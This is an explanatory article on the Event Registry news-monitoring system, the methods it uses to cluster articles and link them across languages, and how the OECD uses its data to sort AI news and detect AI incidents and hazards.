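# Marko Grobelnik, Event Registry and the monitoring of AI in the world's news

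## What is Event Registry, and why does Marko Grobelnik watch AI through the news?

Event Registry is a news-monitoring system that collects articles from online news sources across the world, groups those that report the same event, and indexes each event by date, place, people and topics. Researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI) in Ljubljana, Slovenia, built it, and a spin-off company of the same name now runs it and sells access. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at JSI and one of the system's authors, has used it to follow artificial intelligence in the news. He does much of this with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member states on economic policy. The OECD uses Event Registry for its AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI), a public website of AI policies, data and trends, and for its AI Incidents and Hazards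 Monitor (AIM), which identifies reports of harm that AI has caused or could plausibly cause.

### Events, clusters and concepts

In *Event Registry*, Leban, Fortuna and colleagues (2014) start from the problem that readers want to know about events but get articles. Any one article may give a partial or slanted account and leave readers to find the who, where and when in the text. They acknowledge that there is no accepted definition of an event, so they use "any significant happening in the world".

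One of their examples is the bombing of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. English articles about it would form one cluster, which is a group of similar articles in a single language, and Spanish articles would form another. Once the system matches the two clusters, they make up one event. Both clusters mention Boston, which is a concept. A concept is a person, place, organisation or topic that the system links to its Wikipedia page, so that it counts as the same thing in every language.

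Event Registry's help page *What are events?* still defines events as significant happenings, and now adds the condition that multiple news sources report them. The condition is loose, because the same page also allows an event with a single article. The company says openly that it assumes various publishers will write about something if it matters enough. This lets a machine, which can count articles but cannot judge importance, use coverage in place of significance. However grave a harm is, it never becomes an event if no newsroom reports it, so anyone who counts AI harms this way starts from what editors chose to print.

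### From research project to company

Gregor Leban, Blaž Fortuna, Janez Brank and Grobelnik, all researchers at JSI, wrote the 2014 paper. The Slovenian Research Agency and XLike, an EU-funded research project, supported the work. The demonstration version held about 28,000 events from 420,000 articles, all from two weeks in May 2013. It handled English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Event Registry did not yet focus on AI. *Cross-lingual Global Media Monitoring*, Grobelnik's 2016 seminar abstract, described a general instrument for studying "global social dynamics" that represented world affairs as a changing network of connected events.

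By then the system was close to becoming a business. In *Event Registry*, an undated slide deck from his time as the company's chief executive, Leban calls the firm a JSI spin-off that started in 2017 "through Google funding", and counts Bloomberg, IBM and Nasdaq among its customers. Event Registry's *Our Story* (2018), a page for traders, traces the company back to Quintelligence, a data-mining company that came out of Grobelnik's team at JSI in 2006. The page lists Grobelnik as co-founder and president of Event Registry and Leban as co-founder and chief executive. It also lists Fortuna and Brank, so all four people who wrote the paper were part of the firm.

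Two company posts in 2026, *Becoming a Research Institution* (4 March) and *From Signals to Decisions* (23 March), announced that Event Registry had also become a research organisation, registered with ARIS, the Slovenian Research and Innovation Agency. The registration is a little older than the posts, because COBISS, the Slovenian library and research information system, already had an entry for the company's research group with data of 6 February. A later COBISS entry, *EVENT REGISTRY, spremljanje globalnih medijev, d.o.o*, lists two researchers, Leban and Erik Novak, and one project, on small language models that extract information from texts in European languages. Registration does not show how accurately the system sorts the news. In *Becoming a Research Institution*, Leban warns that when AI systems feed one another, uncertainty compounds and small inconsistencies can grow. AIM is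 a chain of this kind, in which one system groups the articles and others then classify the groups.

### Who does what

Grobelnik has worked on AI since 1985, according to the biography in his seminar notice, and started working at JSI in March 1997, according to COBISS's *Marko Grobelnik*. The OECD's *Marko Grobelnik*, an undated speaker profile, describes him as co-leader of JSI's AI laboratory, chief executive of Quintelligence and co-founder of IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana linked to UNESCO. It also lists him as Slovenia's representative in the OECD's network of AI experts, the Council of Europe's AI committee and the Global Partnership on AI. He was one of four co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on AI incidents, according to the acknowledgements in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The other three came from the European Commission, the US National Institute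 of Standards and Technology and the White House.

JSI is the observatory's core technical partner. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024) report in *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* ("The occurrence of incidents in the use of artificial intelligence") that its researchers also helped design and build the incident monitor. Event Registry collects the articles, groups them into events and tags the events with concepts. The OECD names it as the monitor's data provider in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD publishes the definitions and results, and warns that it does not independently verify the news it displays.

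Grobelnik co-wrote the system, was president of the company in 2018, co-leads the laboratory that is the technical partner, and co-chaired the group that oversaw the monitor. These roles probably help explain why the OECD uses Event Registry rather than another news database. They are also a good reason to want independent checks of the data.

### How much news

The published figures for the system's size conflict, partly because they count different things. In 2014 Leban and colleagues reported that it collected between 100,000 and 200,000 articles a day from about 75,000 sources. The system could process only four languages, which made up 73% of those articles, and the demonstration in the same paper covered 420,000 articles in fourteen days, or only 30,000 a day.

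Later figures for the number of articles are higher. Leban's slides give about half a million a day in 35 languages, and Grobelnik's slide deck of January 2025, *OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*, gives one million. *Learning from AI incidents*, a student's account of an OECD conference panel from The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy, reports that he gave the same figure a month earlier, along with 150,000 sources. The number of sources has not risen as steadily. Grobelnik's 2016 abstract gives more than 300,000, but that includes social media. *Use the power of AI to turn news content into actionable insights*, on Event Registry's own website, claims over 150,000 sources in more than 60 languages.

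The OECD's methodology page is the outlier, with "over 150 000 news articles daily". "Articles" looks like a slip for "sources", but the page may instead have dropped the word "English", because an older OECD note, *Event Registry data*, gives 150,000 as the number of English articles. Even this does not fully reconcile the numbers. English made up half of all articles in 2014, and half of a million is well over 150,000, so either the share of English has fallen sharply or the OECD's figure is old. Most plausibly, the system now takes in about a million articles a day from some 150,000 sources, and the OECD's number describes a smaller or earlier stream.

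### The technology watch

In his slides, Grobelnik calls the project a "real-time technology watch" and describes it as the journey of an innovation. He wants to use the news to understand how AI evolves, detect important innovations early, and even predict the next big thing. His premise is that the ideas that will affect people's lives in the next five to ten years have already been published. If so, one can follow an idea from record to record as it moves out into the world. He lists thirteen stages of this journey, with at least one data source for each.

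| Stage | Data source |
|---|---|
| Academic research | Microsoft Academic Graph/OpenAlex and Scopus (about 200 million papers, 1 million more a month) |
| Projects | Public research grants; the code-sharing site GitHub |
| Informal discussion | Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers |
| Patents | Microsoft Academic Graph |
| Companies | Orbis; Dun & Bradstreet |
| Investment | Preqin (over 20,000 investments) |
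| Jobs | LinkedIn for the supply of skills, Adzuna for the demand |
| Market reaction | Yahoo Finance; Bloomberg |
| Education | StudyPortals (about 3,000 universities, English courses only) |
| Public perception | Google Trends; Twitter |
| Media | Event Registry (1 million news items a day) |
| Incidents | A database under construction (over 1,000 entries) |
| Policy | The OECD's policy database (about 1,000 documents on AI) |

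Parts of this list predate the slides. By the end of August 2024, the incident database "under construction" had become AIM, with 12,883 incidents and hazards, as Grobelnik and colleagues reported that year. The plan still explains where Event Registry fits. News comes eleventh of thirteen, long after the research, so on Grobelnik's own premise new ideas can be discovered earlier elsewhere. News offers volume and speed, with as many new items in a day as the research databases gain in a month, and it shows what happens once people outside the laboratory start to use an idea.

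His worked example reverses the order. Grobelnik traces the "cascading influence" of TensorFlow, Google's software library for building machine-learning models. Media attention came first, followed by projects, academic papers, patents and then an effect on the job market. A second version of the slide adds informal forums. He describes the sequence in causal terms, with the media stage "triggering" projects, which are "resulting in" publications.

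The sequence does not support those verbs. TensorFlow came from one of the most closely watched companies in the world, so reporters could write about it on the day of its release. Programmers need weeks to build something with a new library, and researchers need months to run experiments and get a paper through review. Patent offices usually publish an application about eighteen months after filing, and employers advertise for a skill once they have systems that require it. A single release would produce the same order even if no programmer read the news. On this view, the chart mostly measures the delay built into each record. Showing that press coverage itself influenced developers would require comparing tools of similar quality and backing that got very different amounts of press, and the slides contain no such comparison.

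Grobelnik's other two examples, by contrast, have no media stage. One is the knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, and for which he labels papers, patents and jobs. The other is LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural-network design for sequences such as text, for which he also labels informal forums and projects. LSTM came out of academic research in the 1990s, with no product launch to report. News coverage seems to come early when a large company releases something under a new name, while a technique that spreads among specialists appears first in papers and code. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common either pattern is.

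### Why he wants fast data

One lesson Grobelnik draws from his OECD work is that technology evolves faster than policy makers manage to regulate it. His slides include an example, though he doesn't connect it to this lesson there. The OECD adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019, ChatGPT came out, and the OECD adopted a new definition in October 2023. At the December 2024 panel, he said that new models and functions had appeared so quickly in the preceding weeks that even experts found it hard to keep track. He was still talking about the pace of AI in January 2026, when he discussed superintelligence and the global AI race on the AIDEA podcast, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *The Global AI Race*.

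He also writes that computers become about four times faster every year. Over ten years this compounds to 4¹⁰, or roughly a million, and the slide quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, claiming a gain of that size. But Huang was talking about the processing of large language models, and he credited algorithms and software frameworks as well as chips. For comparison, he put Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, at a hundredfold per decade in its best days, which is a factor of about 1.6 a year. The fourfold figure is weaker than the argument for fast data, which doesn't depend on it. A government that takes years to change a rule needs early notice of what has changed, even if computers improve much more slowly than he says.

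In monitoring incidents, Grobelnik and colleagues have the more specific aim of giving legislators evidence and letting developers learn from past failures. They see automation as the monitor's advantage over collections that human editors maintain, such as the AIAAIC Repository, a public list of AI controversies. A daily feed of classified news can keep up with events better than a small editorial team can, but it lacks an editor's judgement on each case.

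Grobelnik's fullest account so far of what the data show comes from the December 2024 panel. He said that reported incidents rose steeply after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the new ones were "soft", meaning nobody was physically hurt, though they include deepfakes, which can do real damage to a person or a society. Incidents with casualties had not risen in the same way. The panel suggested that this might be because people had not yet given AI much autonomy in areas such as driving and health care. Grobelnik warned that the monitor covers only civilian life, so it does not count deaths from military uses of AI.

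## How does Event Registry recognise one event in many languages?

Any count of AI incidents in the news depends on first deciding which articles report the same event. If software splits one accident into three events, the accident may be counted three times, and if it merges two accidents, one of them is left out of the count. Event Registry groups articles by event before AIM does any grouping of its own.

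Event Registry collects articles, links the names and keywords in them to concepts, and groups similar articles within each language. It then joins groups about the same event across languages and works out a title, date, place and topic for each event. JSI researchers published the method in a series of papers between 2014 and 2017, and the thresholds and test results below date from those years. *News Across Languages* (Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account.

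### From articles to concepts

In 2015 a JSI service called Newsfeed monitored the RSS feeds of about 100,000 news outlets and downloaded each new article. (An RSS feed is a list of new items that a website publishes for other software to read.) Many articles were near-copies, because different outlets often publish almost the same text. Leban, Fortuna and colleagues ignored these copies in all later steps because they add nothing new (*Cross-lingual detection of world events from news articles*, 2014). If fifty newspapers reprint one agency report, it counts as one article.

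The software then looks for concepts, which is harder than matching strings of letters. In an undated slide deck from JSI, Leban shows that "Chicago" can mean a band or a typeface as well as a city, while "Mac" and "Macintosh" can mean the same computer. To choose a meaning, the software combines how often the word has each meaning in general with clues from the surrounding words.

Event Registry labels each concept with the address of its English Wikipedia page, or of the page in the article's own language if there is no English one (Leban, Fortuna and Grobelnik, 2016, *Using News Articles for Real-time Cross-Lingual Event Detection and Filtering*). Slovene "Sonce" and Italian "Sole" therefore get the same label, the address of the English page for the Sun. Each concept also gets a relevance score from 1 to 5, based on how often and where it appears in the article. A new company or product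 without a Wikipedia page gets no label, so the system has to rely on the other words in the article.

### Grouping articles in one language

To group articles, the software turns each one into a list of numbers. It removes very common words such as "the" and cuts the rest down to their stems, so that "flooded" and "flooding" count as one word. Each remaining word then gets a weight:

weight = TF × log(N/DF)

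TF is the number of times the word appears in the article, N is the number of articles in the collection, and DF is the number of those articles that contain the word. For news, Rupnik and colleagues count N and DF over a ten-day window. Suppose the window holds 100,000 articles, of which 50,000 contain "year" and 100 contain "levee". N/DF is then 2 for "year" and 1,000 for "levee". The weight uses the logarithm of N/DF, so one mention of "levee" counts about ten times as much as one mention of "year". A word that appears in every article has a weight of 0, because log 1 is 0.

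The software compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths lets a short article and a long one with the same mix of words score 1.

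Event Registry compares each new article in this way with the centroid of every existing cluster, which is the average of the lists of weights for the cluster's articles. In an invented vocabulary of only three words, "flood", "bridge" and "election", an article about a flood that destroyed a bridge has the weights (3, 4, 0). One existing cluster, about the same bridge, has the centroid (4, 3, 0), and another, about a flood that delayed an election, has (3, 0, 4). As vectors, all three lists have length 5.

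- With the bridge cluster: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- With the election cluster: (3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 9/25 = 0.36

The article joins the bridge cluster, and the software updates that cluster's centroid. If only the election cluster had existed, the article would have started a new cluster, because 0.36 is below the 0.4 threshold that Rupnik and colleagues used. Raising the threshold would split more stories and merge fewer.

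Adding articles one at a time can also produce bad clusters, since an early mistake shifts the centroid and leads to more mistakes. In 2014 Leban and colleagues therefore had the software try to split a cluster in two after every few additions. It kept the split if a statistical criterion favoured two clusters over one. It also looked periodically for pairs of clusters similar enough to merge.

In the 2015 description, the software stops adding articles to a cluster once its oldest article is more than four days old, although the event stays in the database. This keeps the comparison fast and prevents new articles from joining old stories. A lawsuit or scandal that stays in the news for a month therefore becomes several events, because articles from the second week have to start new clusters.

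A cluster becomes an event only when it has enough articles. The minimum was five in 2014. By 2016 it was between three and six, depending on the language, and Leban and colleagues had chosen the values by experiment. The software groups each language separately, so a story with twelve articles, four each in English, Spanish and German, would have produced no event under the 2014 rule.

### Comparing languages without translation

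Cosine similarity works poorly across languages, because an English article and a Spanish one share few words apart from names like "Obama". Rupnik and colleagues decided against translating everything to solve this. Good translation software needed large sets of translated sentences, which many languages lacked, and online services charged money and limited their use. Translation is also harder than necessary, since the system only has to measure how similar two articles are.

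They instead used Wikipedia, which links pages on the same subject across languages. The linked pages are rarely translations, but they cover similar material. The software looks for weighted sums of words that rise and fall together across these pages. For example, a sum with high weights for "earthquake" and "magnitude" in English will tend to be high on the same subjects as a sum with high weights for "terremoto" and "magnitud" in Spanish. This method is called canonical correlation analysis. Each set of matching sums gives one dimension of a shared space, and the working system used 500 dimensions. Once an English and a Spanish article are both placed in this space, the software can compare them by cosine similarity as before.

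With many languages, some pairs have few linked pages or none at all. In the researchers' training data, for example, no Hindi page had a counterpart in Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy. But about 14,400 Hindi pages and 16,600 Piedmontese pages in the same data had English counterparts. English can therefore serve as a "hub" that connects the two. The software looks for the sums that make this total as large as possible:

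ρ(English, Spanish)² + ρ(English, Hindi)² + ρ(English, Piedmontese)² + …

Here ρ is the correlation between the sums in two languages. Each term pairs English with one other language, so 24 languages need 23 terms instead of one for each of the 276 pairs. Before this step, the software compresses each language's vocabulary and keeps mainly the patterns that its pages share with the English pages.

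Rupnik and colleagues tested the hub by taking a Wikipedia page in one language and asking the software to find its counterpart in another. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. English and Spanish scored 97 to 98. Hindi and Piedmontese scored 85 to 87 with no shared pages in the training data, which is strong evidence that the hub works. Haitian Creole and Waray-Waray, a language of the Philippines, scored only 16 to 50, depending on the direction of the search and the number of dimensions. The researchers attribute the low scores to the poor quality of these small Wikipedias, where many pages are near-identical templates about a year, a person or a town. At most 22% of the Creole pages were distinct enough to be useful for training.

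The method is also cheap. One machine with two processors made about two million comparisons a second, or some 160 billion a day.

### Joining clusters in two stages

Even with fast comparisons, the system cannot examine every pair of clusters closely, because 30,000 clusters would make about 450 million pairs. It therefore starts with a rough search that finds, for each article in a cluster, the ten most similar articles in every other language. The clusters containing those articles become the candidates for closer comparison. A cluster of eight English articles leads to at most 80 Spanish articles, and most of these usually fall into a few clusters. The researchers set the number ten by hand, according to the shorter 2017 version of Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues' *News Across Languages*.

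A classifier then decides which candidates to join. It is a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each piece of evidence. It uses three kinds:

- **Article similarity:** how many of the ten-nearest links connect the two clusters, and how strong they are on average.
- **Concepts:** how far the people, places, organisations and keywords in the two clusters overlap.
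- **Place and time:** whether the clusters have the same location, how many hours separate them, and whether their articles mention the same dates.

The classifier can join one English cluster to two Spanish ones, or to none. This flexibility is necessary because newspapers in one language may treat something as two stories when newspapers in another treat it as one.

### How well does the joining work?

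Rupnik and colleagues tested the classifier on 808 pairs of clusters in English, German and Spanish. Two people read the pairs and judged that the clusters covered the same event in 402 pairs and different events in 406. The researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining tenth.

They report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the classifier judged correctly. Precision is the share of the pairs it joined that belonged together, and recall is the share of the pairs belonging together that it joined.

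| Evidence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article similarity | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| Concepts | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Place and time | 54.8% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Article similarity and concepts | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| All three | 89.2% | 88.8% | 90.1% |

Always answering "different" would have scored 50.2%, so place and time alone are almost useless. This is because the candidates are already similar stories from the same few days. Concepts account for most of the accuracy. Adding article similarity to them raises accuracy by 0.9 points, well within the variation of about 2.5 points between test rounds. The shared space is still needed to find the candidates and to compare articles without concept labels. Many articles had no labels in 2015 because labelling them all took too much computing.

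Recall is much worse for small stories. When clusters were matched by article similarity alone, recall was 91.3% for pairs with at least 20 articles between them and 57.5% for pairs with fewer. Accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 77.8%. The published figures imply that only a little over a third of the small pairs were true matches, compared with about three-fifths of the large ones, so a classifier could miss many matches among the small pairs and still be right most of the time.

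A small story that appears in several languages is therefore more likely than a big one to remain split into separate events, so anyone who counts events will overcount little-covered stories relative to famous ones. The minimum number of articles has the opposite effect because it removes the smallest stories, and the test cannot show which effect is larger. The classifier that also uses concepts probably misses fewer small matches, but the researchers did not report its results by size.

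The overall 89% is probably too high for another reason. All 808 pairs came from the rough search, so the test does not count matches that the search missed. It also does not cover the grouping of articles within a language, where errors would carry over into the joining.

The test also covers only three of the 24 languages that the system compared at the time. Rupnik and colleagues chose English, German and Spanish because they have so many articles a day that there are many chances to make wrong links. But these languages also have large Wikipedias, which help with both concepts and the shared space. Accuracy for smaller languages could be better or worse, and the researchers left this to future work. Others could extend the test using the public code and labelled pairs that come with the journal version of the paper, Rupnik, Muhič and colleagues' *Cross-Lingual Document Similarity and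 Event Tracking* (2016).

### Title, date, place and topic

After identifying an event, the system fills in its details from the articles. In the first 2014 paper, Leban and colleagues took the title and summary from the article closest to the centre of the cluster. They used the date that the articles mentioned most, or the average publication date if no date was mentioned often enough. They avoided the earliest publication date because a single old article in the wrong cluster would have dated the event too early. By 2016 they dated events mainly by when reporting intensified, since newspapers often write about summits and product launches in advance.

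The event's location is usually a city that appears often in the articles, especially in the dateline, the opening line that gives a place and date. Datelines can mislead, because some name the city where the reporter wrote the story. In 2016 Leban and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 events to choose among the cities mentioned, and reported 98% accuracy. They don't say whether this is the share of events or of candidate cities classified correctly. If it is the share of cities, the result is less impressive, because most cities in an article are not where the event happened and a classifier could score well by rejecting nearly all of them.

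For topics, the 2016 system used about 5,000 categories from DMOZ, a directory of websites. The researchers would have preferred a list designed for journalism, but they had no labelled articles to train a classifier for it.

### Europe Media Monitor and GDELT

Rupnik and colleagues found only one other service that joined news clusters across languages, the European Commission's Europe Media Monitor. Its developers describe the method in Steinberger, Pouliquen and van der Goot's *An introduction to the Europe Media Monitor family of applications* (2009). The monitor also avoids translation. It compares two clusters by their subject categories, the countries they mention, the people and organisations they name, and the words they happen to share. It weights these four similarities by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, adds them up, and links the clusters if the total is high enough.

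The developers chose these weights by intuition and by looking at examples, and had not confirmed them by experiment. Event Registry learns its weights from labelled pairs, which is better if the pairs resemble the news it has to sort. However, the monitor has an advantage with obscure people because it finds new names in the articles themselves and matches their spellings across languages. A person's name can therefore link two clusters even if that person has no Wikipedia page.

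GDELT, which builds a database of world events from the news, differs more. Each of its events consists of two actors and a relation between them, such as one government criticising another, rather than a group of articles. Most of the possible relations are political. GDELT also translates the news into English before extracting events, from 65 languages according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT Translingual*. The translation has to finish every 15 minutes, so the system lowers the translation quality when there is a lot of news. Translating a typical batch at full quality would take more than 500 hours on a single processor core, which supports the Slovenian researchers' worry about how much computation translation needs. Event Registry's looser definition is probably more useful for following AI, since a faulty product or a new model does not fit easily into a list of mostly political actions.

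### What has changed since

The researchers were still changing the method while they were publishing it. By March 2016 the software closed clusters after five days instead of four, and it compared concepts and dates as well as words when grouping articles in the same language. Leban's slides give 90% accuracy for joining clusters, with a classifier trained on over 1,000 pairs. The first version, in 2014, had reached 87% with 85 pairs. Some of those 85 were random pairs, which are usually easy to tell apart, so the small rise probably understates the improvement.

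The system's current workings are much less clear. On its current help page, Event Registry says that one event can have articles in several languages, but does not explain how it joins them. The company's undated guide for programmers, *Introduction to Event Registry Python SDK*, shows that concepts still have Wikipedia addresses and that users can exclude duplicates or set a minimum number of articles. It gives no similarity threshold, time limit or accuracy figure.

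Newer language models could make the separate joining step unnecessary. In *News Stream Clustering using Multilingual Language Models*, Novak, then at JSI and now in Event Registry's research group, tested an algorithm that puts articles in different languages directly into the same cluster. The approach was promising but needed further changes, Novak found. The company does not mention it in the help page or the guide.

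## How does the OECD pick AI stories and AI incidents out of the news?

Event Registry's events cover every subject in the news. The OECD has to find the small share that concerns AI and, for its incident monitor, AIM, the much smaller share in which AI caused harm or could cause it. In 2020 it sorted AI news with lists of concepts. After AIM started in 2023, a language model trained on labelled sentences picked out the incidents. Since November 2024, general-purpose language models from OpenAI have done this work.

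### The AI news pages

*OECD.AI data from partners* (OECD, 2020) explains how the OECD sorted the AI news on its website. JSI's AI Lab built the news pages from Event Registry's data. The pages grouped articles under the OECD's AI principles, such as transparency and safety, and under 20 policy areas, such as health, tax and transport.

For each principle and policy area, the developers chose a list of relevant concepts from Event Registry's search engine. They filed an article under health if it was about AI and its title or abstract contained at least one concept from the health list. This rule is crude but easy to check, since anyone with the list can see why an article appears. If "hospital" is on the list, an article about an AI company that sponsors a hospital's football team counts as health news. The OECD used a more elaborate method to sort research papers by AI principle, with a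 classifier trained on the 10,000 papers that best matched its keywords and texts on each principle.

The OECD also labelled each article on the pages as positive, neutral or negative, using VADER, an open-source program that its developers had tuned to social media posts. VADER has a list of words, each with a positive or negative value, and rules for adjusting those values. For example, "very" strengthens a word and "not" reverses it. The resulting score lies between -1 and 1. The OECD applied VADER to the first five sentences of each article and counted scores below -0.1 as negative and above 0.1 as positive. It kept the neutral band this narrow because news articles rarely score near either extreme.

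VADER adds up the tone of an article's words, whatever they refer to. The labels therefore don't show the article's "sentiment towards AI", although the OECD's *Live data* page described them that way in July 2024. A report that AI helps doctors find a deadly cancer can come out negative because of "deadly" and "cancer", and a cheerful article about software that spies on employees can come out positive.

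The scores can still be useful when averaged over many articles. If coverage of AI in one country becomes more negative over a year while the mix of subjects stays the same, journalists are probably describing AI in darker terms. But if more of the AI stories are about war or crime, the average will fall even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. The scores also don't measure whether readers agree with what they read, so surveys are a much better guide to public opinion.

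It is unclear whether the news pages are still up to date. In January 2026 the OECD warned that the live-data section was being updated and might not show recent data. On 1 November 2026 it still listed Event Registry as its source of AI news, which suggests it has not abandoned the pages but doesn't show whether new articles are arriving.

### The first incident detector

In *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, the post that announced the test version of AIM, the OECD said it built the monitor because governments needed up-to-date evidence on which AI systems cause harm, and because it wanted to prepare a common way for countries to report incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page adds that AIM provides a "reality check" on whether the OECD's definitions work in practice.

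The original detector checked each sentence separately for an AI incident between two named entities, such as a company and a product. The OECD's example is a news sentence about a Tesla Model S that ran through a junction while on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old. Several pairs in this sentence express an incident: Tesla and Autopilot, Tesla and the Model S, and Autopilot and the person who died.

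The software processed such a sentence in four steps:

1. Two programs found the names in it. One was spaCy, a general tool for analysing text, and the other was Wikifier, which links names to Wikipedia pages.
2. For each pair of names, the software put markers around both and added what kind of thing each one was, such as an organisation or a product.
3. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, turned the marked sentence into lists of numbers. The software kept the two lists that belonged to the markers in front of the names and joined them into one.
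4. A final layer gave each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turned the scores into probabilities. With invented scores of 2 for "AI incident" and 0 for "no incident", the probability of an incident is e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%.

This design works well for car crashes, where reporters usually name the maker, the model and the victim, but less well for other harms. A sentence like "an algorithm wrongly cut the benefits of thousands of families" contains no named pair, so the detector could catch the story only if another sentence had one.

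Looking at single sentences also removes context. One older AIM entry, the OECD's *Nearly 50% of voters say deepfakes had some influence on election decision*, gives a single sentence as the reason for its label. That sentence describes a real problem but no particular event. It reports a survey by the security company McAfee in which 63% of people said they had seen a political deepfake in the previous 60 days.

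The OECD reports that the detector had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%. The developers trained it on 766 incidents and 996 non-incidents, then tested it on 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents it had not seen. A recall of 90% means it found about 220 of the 245 incidents. For its precision to be 89%, it must also have wrongly flagged 26 or 27 non-incidents, about 28% of them.

The developers deliberately chose non-incidents that resembled incidents, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary news was presumably much lower than in this test. High precision, however, was much easier to achieve in the test than in real news, because incidents made up 72% of the test examples but are rare in the news. A program that flagged every example would have achieved a precision of 72% and a recall of 100%. We therefore can't infer from the 89% precision what share of AIM's entries were correct.

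A second, smaller model sorted the incidents by severity, harm type and affected group, using the original sentence and the two after it. It scored 76% for severity and had a precision of 69% and a recall of 66% for the affected groups. It had to choose one of seven harm types, and chose the right one only 57% of the time. Some of these errors are understandable, because a deepfake can damage a person's reputation, finances and mental health at once, but only one answer counted as correct. Still, these labels were very noisy data for comparing financial with psychological harm.

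AIM took the headline and summary of each entry from a single article. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found that it chose the article from the outlet with the highest Alexa rank, a measure of web traffic. Amazon closed the ranking service in 2022, two years before Ledford collected the data. Grobelnik and colleagues describe the system of that period as fully automatic. They suggest verifying the reports in future through manual checks, fake-news detection and comparison of independent sources.

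### What counts as an incident or a hazard?

The older detector defined an AI incident loosely, as an unexpected or unintended event involving AI that led to harm, potential harm or a departure from expected performance. It also counted any algorithm that took over part of a decision as AI, even a simple statistical formula for credit scores.

In May 2024 the OECD published the definitions that AIM now uses. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

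- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The new definitions separate actual from potential harm and also cover deliberate misuse better. A scammer's deepfake does what the scammer intends, so it didn't fit the earlier wording, "unexpected or unintended", well, but it is clearly a use of AI that leads to harm.

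The words "indirectly" and "plausibly" leave a lot of room for interpretation. On 12 November 2026 the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident. According to the AI-written explanation, AI had helped the company outsource the work, and the job losses violated labour rights. Losing a job harms the worker, but it does not by itself breach labour law. The hazards on the same page included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components and Norway's limits on new data centres, which was listed because data centres could cause power shortages. Many of the entries will surprise a reader who expects "AI hazard" to mean a dangerous AI system.

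### The present method

The OECD's expert group on AI incidents started AIM and is developing it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropic organisation. Microsoft's Azure cloud service powers the data processing. AIM now has five steps:

1. AIM retrieves events from Event Registry that have an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car or facial recognition. About 1,000 events a day go through the analysis.
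2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, takes Event Registry's summary of each event and removes those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The same process classifies the individual articles in each event, using their content instead of the summary. The event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, severity, type of harm and affected groups. It uses three articles from different outlets, and AIM chooses these by each outlet's rank in its own country.
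5. AIM compares the new summary with those of existing entries and finds the ten most similar. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and cosine similarity. Then o3-mini decides whether any of the ten belong with the new event. If none do, AIM creates a new entry.

The OECD illustrates the article check with an event that the models first classify as an incident. The models then classify two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of an event's articles is about an incident or hazard, AIM reclassifies the event as unrelated.

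The OECD doesn't make clear what happens when most of an event's articles are unrelated but one describes an incident. AIM probably ignores the unrelated articles. If they counted in the vote, a majority of them should be enough to remove the event, and the OECD would hardly need a separate rule for events in which every article is unrelated. If AIM does ignore them, a single misclassified article could keep an irrelevant event in the database.

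The later steps process only the events that the concept search in step 1 finds. If the articles about a faulty benefits system mention only "software" or "a computer error", Event Registry may not attach an AI concept to the event, and in that case the language models will never receive it.

AIM writes the summary and details when it adds an entry, and the OECD's description of the process includes no step for updating them. If investigators find a week after a crash that the driver had switched Autopilot off, the original summary may therefore stay unchanged. The summary can also contradict the label. One entry from November 2026 summarises a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad, India, and states that AI-assisted attacks had led to significant financial fraud. The explanation below it states that no harm had occurred yet, and AIM lists the event as a hazard.

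Timing affects the number of entries too. AIM runs every day on events from the previous one to four days, which gives newspapers time to report a story and Event Registry time to group the articles. The OECD warns that articles published after this period are likely to form a separate event. The merging step should combine some of these with the original event, but an article about a trial may have little in common with the summary of the accident that led to it.

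The OECD's published description of its method may also be out of date. Its wording was the same in December 2026 as in September 2025, and the models it names are several generations old. It lists only three categories (incident, hazard and unrelated), but the explanations on the front page in November 2026 also mention "Complementary Information", for updates on past incidents, and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has therefore changed its categories without updating the description, and it may have changed the models too.

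Throughout that period, the OECD also said it was still reclassifying incidents from before November 2024 with the new method. Until it finishes, the database may contain labels from both the old and new methods.

### Why are incidents hard to find?

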